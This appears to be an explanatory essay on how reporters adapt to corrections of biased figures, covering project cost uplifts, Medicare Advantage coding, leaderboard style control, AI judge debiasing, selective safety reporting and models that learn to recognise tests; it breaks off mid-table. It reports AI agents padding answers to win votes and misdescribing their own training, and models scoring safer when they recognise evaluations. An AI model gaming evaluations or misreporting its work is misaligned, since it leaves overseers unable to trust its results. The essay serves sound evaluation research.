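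Unlike formulas, people can also feel awkward about rejecting advice. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, participants chose between two die rolls, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers could gain only if the participant picked the worse roll. Among participants who received bad advice, 52 percent followed it when they didn't know about this conflict of interest, and 81 percent did when the adviser had disclosed the conflict. After the disclosure, they trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would suggest that the adviser was corrupt. They followed bad advice far less often when an outside source told them about the conflict privately.

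So a mechanical correction would fix the insufficient discount in the jar and house experiments, but it would not stop advisers from exaggerating more. An evaluator that based its discount on older, less exaggerated advice would still subtract too little.

### Uplifts for project budgets

Planners of large public projects tend to underestimate costs, partly out of optimism and partly because a cheap project is easier to get approved. Since 2003, the British Treasury has told them to add a percentage to their base estimate, called an uplift for optimism bias. Mott MacDonald, a consultancy, derived the original percentages from its review of 50 large projects. The upper figures were 24 percent of capital cost for standard buildings and 66 percent for non-standard civil engineering. Planners start from the upper figure and can reduce it by showing that they have dealt with the usual causes of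 overruns.

Transport planners use a related method called reference class forecasting. It ignores the details of the project at first and looks at how similar projects turned out:

1. Choose a group of comparable finished projects.
2. Work out how far each one's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Decide what risk of exceeding the budget is acceptable, and add the percentage that would have kept the risk that low in the comparison group.

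In 2004 guidance for Britain's Department for Transport, Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI recommended adding 40 percent to a rail project's cost estimate to get an even chance of staying within budget. To cut the risk of an overrun to one in five, they recommended adding 57 percent.

The original comparison projects predated uplifts, so they show only how far planners underestimate costs when they don't expect an uplift. Planners who do expect one may have reason to lower their base estimates. If a ministry will pay no more than £150 million, a railway with a base estimate of £110 million goes over the limit when a 40 percent uplift raises it to £154 million. Trimming the base estimate to £107 million would bring the total back under the limit. Planners can also get a smaller uplift without changing the base estimate, by claiming to have dealt with more of the risks or by choosing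 a comparison group with smaller cost overruns.

The most encouraging evidence for uplifts is a comparison by Park, in which the average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after their introduction. But an overrun is the final cost measured against the budget, and an uplift raises the budget, so the overrun has to fall unless planners cancel the whole uplift or final costs rise with the budget. For a project with a base estimate of £100 million and a final cost of £138 million, a 31 percent uplift reduces the overrun from 38 percent to about 5 percent, even without better planning or building.

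The same improvement could also hide a lot of anticipation, as these invented cases show. Each has a final cost of £138 million.

| Case | Base estimate | Budget | Overrun against budget | Overrun against base estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uplift | £100m | £100m | 38% | 38% |
| 31% uplift, planners do not respond | £100m | £131m | 5% | 38% |
| 57% uplift, planners trim the base by 16% | £84m | £131m | 5% | 65% |
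| 31% uplift, planners cancel all of it | £76m | £100m | 38% | 81% |

A fall to 5 percent makes complete cancellation unlikely, but is consistent with both the second and third rows. To tell which row applies, researchers need the base estimates, without any uplift, from before and after the change. If the final cost still exceeds the base estimate by about 38 percent, planners have probably not responded, but if the gap has widened, they may have trimmed their estimates.

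A wider gap between base estimates and final costs would not prove that planners had become less candid. Contractors who know that a project has £131 million to spend may find ways to spend it, which would widen the gap even if the base estimate were honest. Independent engineers could separate the two explanations by pricing the original designs without knowing the planners' figures. If their prices exceed the planners' by more than they used to, the planners have become less candid. A simple before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that the projects, or the way departments manage them, changed over the same period.

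Even so, uplifts can help a treasury avoid running out of money, because they make the budget more realistic whatever happens to the base estimate. But they help it work out which of two railways is cheaper only if both sets of planners respond in the same way.

### How diagnoses become payments

Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Members can choose traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, or a private plan through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the private insurer a fixed amount for each member, with more for those in worse health. In *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, projects that the government will pay these plans $615 billion in 2026.

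The payment depends on a risk score, the sum of points for a member's age, sex and recorded diagnoses. *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the example of a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure. His raw score is 1.034, which standard adjustments reduce to 0.912, so a plan that receives $12,000 for an average person receives $10,943 for him. If the insurer searches his medical records and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, nearly $2,000 more.

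Traditional Medicare pays doctors mostly for the procedures they perform, so they have little reason to record every condition. The government estimates the points for each diagnosis from these doctors' records. A private plan that records more conditions for the same person therefore gets a higher score than the government intended, even if every diagnosis is true. MedPAC calls this tendency coding intensity. It estimates that in 2023 insurers received about $34 billion for diagnoses that came from health questionnaires or searches of medical records and appeared in no other record of care that year. That was about half of the effect of coding intensity.

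Some evidence suggests that the extra diagnoses don't reflect sicker members. MedPAC cites a study by Oseran and colleagues, based on laboratory results and medical records, that found obesity no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. It also cites other researchers who found that private plans reported obesity 96 percent more often than traditional Medicare did in the data that determine payment. Diabetes, however, really was more common in the private plans.

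### One cut for every insurer

Since 2010, the law has required the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to reduce private plans' risk scores to offset their heavier coding of diagnoses. The reduction was 3.41 percent through 2013. Congress set a minimum of about 4.9 percent for 2014, which rose to 5.9 percent by 2018. CMS may reduce scores by more than the minimum but has never done so. Its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the reduction at 5.9 percent for 2027.

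The cut multiplies every score by 0.941. If a plan's scores are 20 percent too high, they are still about 13 percent too high after the cut (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.129). If a plan codes exactly like traditional Medicare, its scores end up 5.9 percent too low. The cut is right only for a plan whose scores are about 6.3 percent too high.

Few plans are close to that figure. MedPAC estimates that in 2024 about half of the insurers, covering 16 percent of members, coded so lightly that the cut left them underpaid. Eight insurers had scores more than 20 percent above the level in traditional Medicare. A larger uniform cut would bring the average closer to the truth but take even more from the insurers that code lightly. A larger subtraction similarly penalised the honest developers in the mixed group described earlier.

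Insurers that code less heavily than their rivals also find it harder to attract customers. In a MedPAC illustration, two plans have the same quality rating and the same members, who cost each plan $900 a month, but the second plan codes more heavily, so its average risk score is 1.03 rather than 0.97. The second plan can offer extra benefits worth $52 a month, compared with $15 for the first, which helps it attract customers.

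### How much coding the cut leaves uncorrected

MedPAC's estimates have changed considerably. In March 2025, it estimated that private plans' scores for that year were 16 percent higher than comparable scores in traditional Medicare before the cut, and about 10 percent higher after it. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported that this difference accounted for $40 billion of a projected $84 billion in extra payments. A year later, MedPAC lowered the 16 percent estimate to 12 percent. For 2026, it projects that scores will be 10 percent higher before the cut and 4 percent higher after it, with the remaining 4 percent worth $22 billion.

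| Estimate | Year it describes | Excess before the cut | Excess after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC, March 2025 | 2025 | 16% | 10% |
| MedPAC, March 2026 | 2025 | 12% | 6% |
| MedPAC, March 2026 | 2026 | 10% | 4% |
| CMS staff, old scoring model | 2022 | not given | 10% |
| CMS staff, new model applied to the same year | 2022 | not given | 1.5–2% |

The fall from 2025 to 2026 comes mainly from a new scoring model, V28, which CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. It removed some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often and limited the points for others. Two factors of about equal size explain most of the revision to the 2025 figure. The new model reduced scores more than MedPAC had expected, and coding under the old model had grown more slowly. The revision lowered the cut needed to remove the whole excess for 2025 from about 14 percent to about 11 percent.

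The last row of the table gives the government's much lower figure of 1.5 to 2 percent. KFF points out that the CMS staff were estimating how large the excess would have been in 2022 if V28 had already applied. For the model actually in use that year, they found the same 10 percent as MedPAC. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for a group that promotes Medicare Advantage, contrasts the lower figure with MedPAC's earlier 10 percent as a reason to doubt MedPAC's methods. The lower figure is also compatible with an excess of 4 percent in 2026, because coding has usually grown from year to year.

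Buck has a better point in citing the Healthcare Leadership Council, which reported that a change of method nearly quadrupled MedPAC's estimate of overpayments for 2024 while the programme stayed the same. A jump that large shows how much the estimate depends on assumptions, even if the new method is better. MedPAC assumes that groups with the same mix of age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (the programme for people on low incomes) and residence in institutions are equally healthy on average. If private plans attract sicker people within those groups, its estimate is too high. MedPAC says that adding other characteristics made little difference.

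AHIP, the insurers' trade association, makes another objection in *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025). CMS reviews coding patterns every year, and for 2026 it concluded that the minimum cut was "sufficient to reflect differences in coding patterns". AHIP treats this as a rejection of MedPAC's 16 percent estimate. That figure has since proved too high, but CMS's own staff estimate that an excess remains after the cut, even with the new scoring model.

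### Whether the cut itself caused more coding

These estimates measure how much heavier coding is in private plans, not what it would have been without the cut, so they don't show that the cut made insurers record more diagnoses. Every insurer faces the same percentage, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The percentage rose in 2014, but CMS began phasing in another new scoring model that year, which also changed what insurers gained from particular diagnoses. The cut has stayed at 5.9 percent since 2018, yet MedPAC's estimate of coding intensity rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 17 percent in 2023. That growth could be a slow reaction to the cut, but insurers had plenty of other reasons to keep searching for diagnoses that raise their payments.

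The payment formula gives insurers no direct reason to respond to the cut by recording more diagnoses. In KFF's example, recording morbid obesity is worth about $2,090 without the cut and $1,970 with it. Because the cut is a percentage, it makes each extra diagnosis slightly less valuable, so an insurer that searches until the next diagnosis costs as much to find as it brings in should search a little less. The managers in Stein's model likewise gained nothing by inflating more when investors deducted more.

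The cut could still increase coding indirectly. An insurer that codes accurately loses 5.9 percent of its risk-adjusted payments and has to compete with rivals that lose nothing overall. It might start searching records for more diagnoses to stay in business, even though each diagnosis pays less than before. Researchers could check whether the insurers that had coded least increased their coding most when the cut rose, although a randomised test would be more convincing.

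Insurers can more easily get around rules that target particular diagnoses or records, because these rules leave open other routes to the same payment. MedPAC saw coding grow faster in 2015, while CMS was phasing in the earlier scoring model, and expected insurers to adapt to V28 in the same way. It projected that coding intensity in 2024 would be 6.9 percentage points lower under V28 than under the old model. The actual difference was 8.8 points, so the expected adaptation did not show in the first year. But V28 determined only a third of the payment that year, and MedPAC warns that later coding could grow faster or slower than it projects. In *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) suggest further research on how insurers respond to the new model.

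Another test will come in 2027, when CMS will mostly stop counting diagnoses that insurers add from medical records without linking them to a particular visit. CMS expects this to reduce average payments by about 1.5 percent. In *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, Fiedler (2026) warns that insurers may recover many of the lost diagnoses by linking them to visits or by getting doctors to report them directly. In the full letter, Fiedler (2026) notes that unlinked diagnoses raised risk scores by about 1.8 percent in 2021. Unless that effect has grown a lot since then, CMS seems to have assumed that insurers will recover very few of the lost diagnoses.

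CMS has some grounds for that assumption. Insurers submitted 88.8 million unlinked records in 2023, and CMS could not match about 85 percent of them to any reported visit, even when it allowed the dates to differ by three days. But it also told insurers they can still get credit for valid diagnoses by linking records or reporting the visits properly. Some recovery would therefore be legitimate under the new rule, though it would still reduce the savings. In a fact sheet, CMS (2026) also expects the general growth in coding to raise scores by 2.5 percent in 2027, which is more than the rule should lower them.

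Fiedler considers a larger uniform cut a possible alternative, since insurers can't avoid it by rearranging paperwork and it creates no new compliance costs. However, it is unfair to insurers that code lightly. KFF mentions a compromise in which insurers that coded more heavily in earlier years would face larger cuts. This would be fairer, but a diagnosis recorded today could also reduce an insurer's payments later, so insurers might code less during the years that determine their cut and more heavily afterwards.

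### Gains, costs and audits compared

The advisers, planners and insurers all had something to gain from a higher or lower figure, but they faced different limits.

| Reporter | Gain from misreporting | Cost of misreporting | Chance of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory adviser | Up to $5.50 in a round, with no further gain past a set overestimate | Guilt and the risk that the listener ignores the advice | True values announced in later rounds, without any penalty |
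| Project planner | Approval of a project that would otherwise look too expensive | Criticism if costs overrun, often years later | The final cost shows the total error but not who caused it |
| Health insurer | About $3,400 a year for a typical common diagnosis | Staff and software to find diagnoses, and repayment of unsupported ones | Audits of about 5 percent of contracts a year for payment years up to 2017 |

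How the gain changes as the bias grows seems to matter more than how large the gain is. The laboratory advisers had a ceiling on their pay, so a discount from the listener moved them further below it and gave them a reason to exaggerate more. The planners often face a cost limit, and those just above it have to take a pound off their estimate for every pound the uplift adds to get under it. The insurers have by far the most money at stake, but each extra diagnosis earns them about the same amount, so a percentage cut gives them little reason to add more diagnoses. Heavy coding under the cut is therefore weak evidence that the cut backfired. A small bias among planners near a spending limit, however, could grow quickly once they faced an uplift.

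Audits have put little financial pressure on insurers so far. CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007 and recovered $13.7 million. It carried out no audits for the next three payment years. In later audits it typically checked 201 members per contract, and for payment years up to 2017 it could reclaim money only for those members. CMS has since changed the rules so it can apply the error rate it finds among the members it checks to more of a contract's members, but insurers have challenged the changes in court.

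Even frequent audits would address only part of the bias, because auditors check whether the medical record supports a diagnosis, not whether a doctor in traditional Medicare would have recorded it. An insurer that finds a real but previously unrecorded condition passes the audit and keeps the money, so penalties for false reports don't reduce that part of the bias.

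## How AI developers respond to corrected scores

Many AI developers compete on public leaderboards, where people or AI judges see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Judges tend to favour long, well-formatted answers, and since 2024 several leaderboards have corrected for this. These corrections, unlike Medicare's uniform cut, depend on how each model writes, so they lower scores most for the models that benefit most from the judges' preference.

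### Taking length out of a win rate

AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The score is the model's average chance of winning. The test's designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters had shown a similar preference for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) then showed that a developer could easily exploit this preference. Asking the baseline model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 64.3 percent. Asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9 percent.

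Their correction begins with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d. The number φ measures how strongly length sways the judge, and ψγ accounts for differences in difficulty between instructions. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, where a sum of zero gives 50 percent, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set d to zero and average the predicted probabilities. If θ is −0.4, the length term is 0.8 and the difficulty term is zero for a typical instruction, the model wins about 60 percent of the time, but its corrected win rate is about 40 percent.

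With the correction for length, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the concise and detailed prompts. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07), and human voters also like long answers.

This deduction grows with the length of the answer, unlike a flat subtraction, so if φ is correct, padding does not raise the corrected score. Asking one weaker model, Claude 2.1, for more detail still raised its corrected score from 25.3 to 30.3 percent, perhaps because some of the detail was useful.

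The regression also lets developers cheat in a new way, by cutting every weak answer to a few characters and leaving the strong ones at full length. The heavy losses would then all be on very short answers, so the regression would attribute them to length and predict far too high a win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7 percent but the corrected one was 25.9 percent. Penalising large values of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 percent. The researchers were testing their own method and did not report catching any developer doing this.

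### Style control on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which covers an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The regression is

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

where β is a model's strength and each z compares the two answers on one feature. For length, z is the difference divided by the sum, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 do not. The corrected ranking uses only the β values, which amounts to setting every z to zero.

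Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, an answer longer by one standard deviation would win about 56 percent of the time. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were all about 0.03 or less. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS acknowledged that length can go with quality. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the correction removes credit for both. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether corrected rankings track ability better, using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven outside capability tests. None of the differences was statistically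 clear, so the correction may not have made the ranking less accurate, but a developer whose model fell in the corrected ranking could reasonably dispute that it had been overrated.

### Whether developers changed their models

Developers certainly tune their models for leaderboards. It is much less clear that they have responded to the corrections.

When Dubois and colleagues applied their correction to existing results, the biggest drops in score were among openly available models whose developers had trained them on preference ratings. This is consistent with developers having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers, but they would have done so to raise the *uncorrected* score. The same thing can happen through training alone. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that a model trained to score well with an automatic scorer biased towards length and formatting ended up writing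 answers far longer than any the scorer had learned from.

Private testing is better documented. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would have been too high by about two standard deviations of random error. Style control didn't cause this selection and wouldn't remove the excess, which comes from chance variation in the votes. The study covered January 2024 to April 2025, before style control became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

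Tone is the most suggestive case of developers responding to a correction. Arena, the organisation that now runs the leaderboard, noticed that newer models sounded more emotional and added emoji and tone to the regression. In the resulting ranking, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Developers may have turned to tone, which style control ignored, once formatting no longer raised their scores. But cheerful answers would have won votes even without style control, so developers already had the same reason to train for them before it was introduced.

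*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents the job of a development team. Each agent trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants in blind votes. In a second round, each agent received between 213 and 276 of the comparisons involving its own assistant and had three more days to improve the assistant. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its instructions and training data to produce longer answers. Five of the ten assistants wrote longer answers in the second round.

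These agents were responding to votes, since the instructions promised a bonus for doing well with human evaluators and did not mention style control. The results also show that padding is hard to recognise. The typical answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's *style-controlled* rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Pure padding shouldn't raise a rating that already adjusts for length, so the original answers were probably too short to be useful. The model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed near the top.

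Huang and colleagues refitted the style coefficients in each round. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 to 0.39, and the coefficient for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. The two rounds' margins of error overlap, so these changes could be chance. If they were real, a developer that had trained its model to suit the first round's correction would have faced a different one in the second.

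Researchers could look for a response to style control by comparing models from before and after May 2025 to see whether answers became shorter and plainer but also more cheerful. They would need a comparison group, such as developers who ignore the leaderboard, because writing style also changes for other reasons. Until someone does this, the offset share for style control is unknown.

### Moving effort to features nobody corrects

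Even when a score is perfectly corrected for length, a developer may be able to raise it through another feature the judge favors. Suppose a team has 25 days to tune a model's style. Before any correction, x days spent on length add 4√x points to the model's score and y days spent on a cheerful tone add 3√y, so both have diminishing returns. The team gains the most by spending 16 days on length and 9 on tone, because one more day on either would then add about half a point.

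| Situation | Days on length | Days on tone | Points from length | Points from tone | Excess left in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Length corrected, same tuning | 16 | 9 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Length corrected, team adapts | 0 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Judging by the leaderboard's records, the correction should remove 16 of the 25 points. It removes only 10, because the team moves its 16 spare days to working on tone and gains 6 points there. Checking whether the length correction still worked would not reveal this, because length no longer adds points.

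The result depends on the team having a fixed amount of time. If it could hire separate people for each feature, it would already have made every worthwhile change to tone, and correcting for length would not affect that work. The effect can also be good. If the team switched from length to factual accuracy instead of tone, real quality would rise by 6 points. Anyone correcting scores should therefore find out what developers would work on instead before deciding which feature to correct.

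Correcting for one feature can also leave a gap when that feature usually appears with another. LMSYS found that lists had a coefficient of 0.111 when the regression left out length and 0.031 when it included length. Correcting for length therefore also removes much of the reward for lists, as long as lists appear mainly in long answers. A developer that put lists into short answers could keep more of that reward.

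Adding features to the regression helps only until developers find ones it leaves out. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more varied vocabulary won more often, even after they allowed for length, formatting and readability. An answer one standard deviation higher in vocabulary variety had 16.8 percent better odds of winning, compared with 8.3 percent for length. Standard style control doesn't adjust for vocabulary. But varied vocabulary may also be a sign of a more specific and useful answer, so correcting for it could penalise good writing.

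### When comparisons can reveal a judge's bias

AI judges are much cheaper than human voters, but their preferences differ. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the formatted answer 76 percentage points more often than the plain one, and GPT-4o chose it 10 points more often. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time. Llama 3.3 also favoured answers with added filler, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones, so a length correction suited to one would be wrong for the other.

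A corrector might hope to estimate each judge's bias from its choices. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this can be impossible. In their model, the probability that a judge picks answer a over answer b is

σ(θ_a − θ_b + c(x_a − x_b) + κ)

where θ is an answer's true quality, x records whether it is elaborate, c is the judge's taste for elaboration and κ is any preference for the answer it sees first. Suppose the judge's choices put an elaborate answer 2 points above a plain one. The elaborate answer could really be 2 points better. The two could be equally good, with the judge adding 2 points for elaboration, or the elaborate one could be a point worse, with the judge adding 3. All three accounts predict exactly the same choices.

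In 48 sets of real judgments, multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about c. Its value usually depends on an assumption built into the software that elaborate answers are on average no better than plain ones. The correction improves results when that assumption is nearly true. On summaries of news articles, where longer ones were better, the correction lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52 to 43 percent.

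Style control on Chatbot Arena partly escapes this problem. The regression gives each model a single strength score, but a model's answers vary in length, so its longer answers can be compared with its shorter ones. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use similar variation to estimate a length coefficient of 0.163 for judges on a standard chatbot test, with a 95 percent interval from 0.058 to 0.268. This still assumes that a model's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones. They also estimate that the judge favours its own company's models by 0.411. A model's maker never varies, so the proof would apply to this estimate unless judges from other companies rated the same models. Katoch and colleagues give no interval for this figure, and the favoured company's models moved up after the correction, when removing favouritism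 should have moved them down.

One of the two remedies Xu and colleagues offer is to write each answer in both a plain and an elaborate version. Both versions have the same content, so θ cancels out and any preference between them directly measures the judge's taste in style.

The other remedy uses a few comparisons that people or a stronger judge have already decided. The corrector switches the correction on only if the corrected scores agree with these trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected ones do. With 10 or more labels, the corrector never switched on a harmful correction in 60 sets of answers, which puts the true rate of such mistakes below about 6 percent. But it switched on helpful corrections only 34 percent of the time with 10 labels and 59 percent with 40. An evaluator who would rather miss a helpful correction than apply a harmful one could accept that.

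Many judges don't need the correction. Xu and colleagues tested 15, and five cheap but competent ones found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers with it. The strongest judges already found nearly all of the best answers, and the correction made Claude Haiku 4.5's results slightly worse.

### Judges that stop choosing

An evaluator can tell the judge to ignore presentation instead of adjusting the scores. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this on answers with citations and source labels. In one set of pairs that human annotators mostly considered tied, GPT-5.5 chose the slightly weaker answer about half the time when that answer had citations. Strict instructions to ignore the citations reduced that to zero.

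The researchers then tried 100 pairs with a moderate difference in quality. Both answers reached the right conclusion, but one had citations and a missing or weakened step in its reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of the pairs. GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time under ordinary instructions but only 2 percent of the time under the strictest ones, when it called almost everything else a tie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash fell to between 11 and 15 percent. The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, but Claude fell to 71.5 percent even under a milder one that told the judge to put correctness first.

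Only pairs of answers with a known, moderate difference showed the damage. A check for bias alone would have suggested that the correction had worked, since the judges had stopped rewarding citations. A check for obvious mistakes would also have missed the damage, because the judges still picked the correct answer over a wrong one at least 93 percent of the time. A safety evaluation would have the same problem if its judge still recognised dangerous answers but rated a careful safeguard and a sloppy one as equal.

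Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the judges' lost ability by splitting the work into two steps. The first rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and gaps, and the second compares the records. The judges then chose the better answer at least 96.5 percent of the time. The procedure costs more than five times as much as a single judgment, and the first step already does some of the judging by listing what each answer is missing.

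### Safety metrics that developers publish themselves

Somebody else runs the comparison on a leaderboard, but a developer makes most of the choices in its own system card, the document that describes a new model and its test results. The developer picks the tests, the settings and the number of attempts, and decides what counts as a failure. Each choice can change the result, even if every statement in the card is true.

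Huang and colleagues ran the same four safety tests on every model in their experiment. Between the two rounds, the model trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash became more honest under pressure, rising from 63.0 to 79.3 on the MASK test. But it also gave more useful help with harmful requests, which StrongREJECT measures, and its score on that test rose from 2.6 to 24.5. A developer that published only the MASK result would make the model seem to have become safer.

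The definition of failure matters just as much. StrongREJECT scores the content of the answers, but a developer could simply count refusals.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | StrongREJECT score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before any assistant training | 61% | 16.9 |
| Trained by Muse Spark 1.3 | 64% | 31.4 |
| Trained by Grok 4.7 | 63% | 34.4 |
| Trained by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54% | 43.6 |
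| NVIDIA's own assistant | 99% | 1.0 |

The models trained by Muse and Grok look slightly safer than the base model when measured by refusals, but they were about twice as harmful when measured by the help they gave, because the base model's answers were seldom coherent enough to be useful. How unreadable answers are counted can also change a score. On a test of social bias called BBQ, the MiniMax-trained model scored 56.9 percent in the second round, but 1,877 of its 5,000 answers contained no readable choice. Leaving those out would raise the score to about 91 percent.

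Settings can matter more than the choice of model. Huang and colleagues re-tested NVIDIA's assistant with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, as NVIDIA recommends, and came within 2.7 points of the published score on all six tests. With reasoning off, it scored 33.3 instead of 74.7 on an instruction-following test. The published figures were accurate, but they would mislead anyone who planned to run the model without reasoning. These tests measured capability, and changing the setting could raise or lower a safety score.

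More attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries ten times has a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Adjustments that developers can foresee

A developer that knows how outsiders will adjust its figures can choose which figures to report with the adjustment in mind. Suppose a regulator doubles every self-reported failure rate, to allow for optimism, and requires the result to be below 3 percent. A developer's system fails on 0.5 percent of single attempts, or about 2.5 percent of the time when an attacker has five. Both rates are accurate, but the five-attempt rate doubles to 5 percent, which is over the limit. The developer can pass by reporting the single-attempt rate instead, which doubles to 1 percent.

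Specific adjustments leave less room than a general discount, though developers can prepare for those too.

| Developer's choice | Adjustment an outsider could make | How a developer could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Which tests to report | Treat a missing result as a bad one | Run several tests of each kind and report the easiest |
| Which settings to use | Re-run the test with standard settings | Tune the model for those settings |
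| How many attempts to allow | Convert every figure to the same number of attempts | Pick attacks for which the conversion is too lenient |
| What counts as a failure | Have another judge grade the same answers | Train the model to write in a way that judge favours |

An evaluator may also adjust scores to account for models behaving better when they recognise a test. That gives a developer a reason to report fewer signs of recognition, or to measure recognition in a way that finds fewer.

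Reporting rules cover only some of how developers test their models and present the results. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when they release a new frontier model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not specify which tests, settings or number of attempts developers must use. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods and to document their attempts to break the safeguards. They must describe their criteria and metrics in documentation that regulators can request, so the public may never see how a developer defined a failure.

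Singh and colleagues propose restricting these choices more directly. They want the Chatbot Arena leaderboard to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to let each company test only a few versions at once, for example three. A similar rule for safety tests would require developers to register each test before running it and to publish the result whatever it was. The rule would work only if someone could detect unregistered runs. Huang and colleagues could do so because their agents worked on a shared system that recorded every job. When they compared those records with the agents' descriptions of their own models, they found errors in some descriptions, including errors about the amount of training and the hardware used.

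## How trained models come to anticipate a test

A developer who reports every result honestly can still publish misleading scores, because the model itself may have adapted to testing. This can happen at either of the two main stages of building a language model.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict text that includes papers, news stories and forum posts about how people test AI systems, so it can learn what tests usually look like and which behaviour they reward. Later, in reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike learning from text, this route to anticipation requires no intention, and it works even if the model has never read about tests.

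Anyone correcting for a bias needs to know how a model came to anticipate the test. Keeping the test's design out of the training text might stop the model from learning it by reading, but it wouldn't prevent habits that the grader rewards.

### Reading about how tests are built

In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation meta-knowledge, their term for what a model has learned in training about how tests are typically built. It differs from ordinary contamination, in which a test's own questions leak into the training text and the model memorises the answers.

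The researchers picked seven traits that are common in tests: answers that are easy to verify, conflicting goals, ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, inconsistent environments, placeholder text and unusual access. They generated about 15 million tokens of documents describing each trait, about 106 million in total, and trained three released models (Nemotron, Qwen3 and GLM 4.7 Flash) on them. They then ran five safety benchmarks and three benchmarks of general ability.

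Any extra training can change a model's behaviour, so the experiments also needed controls. For Qwen3 and GLM, the control was the same model after training on random web pages. For Nemotron, it was a model, taken from earlier research, that had learned to associate type hints, a style of Python code, with being tested.

The first five columns of figures below show how often each model refused. Higher refusal rates are safer, except in the column for harmless requests. The last column shows how often each model took a harmful action in simulated workplace scenarios.

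| Model | Version | AgentHarm | StrongREJECT | Triggers, hypothetical / real | OR-Bench, toxic requests | OR-Bench, harmless requests | Harmful workplace actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Original | 9.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% / 68.0% | 72.0% | 4.5% | 39.7% |
| Nemotron | Test traits | 30.7% | 55.9% | 55.5% / 68.5% | 80.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
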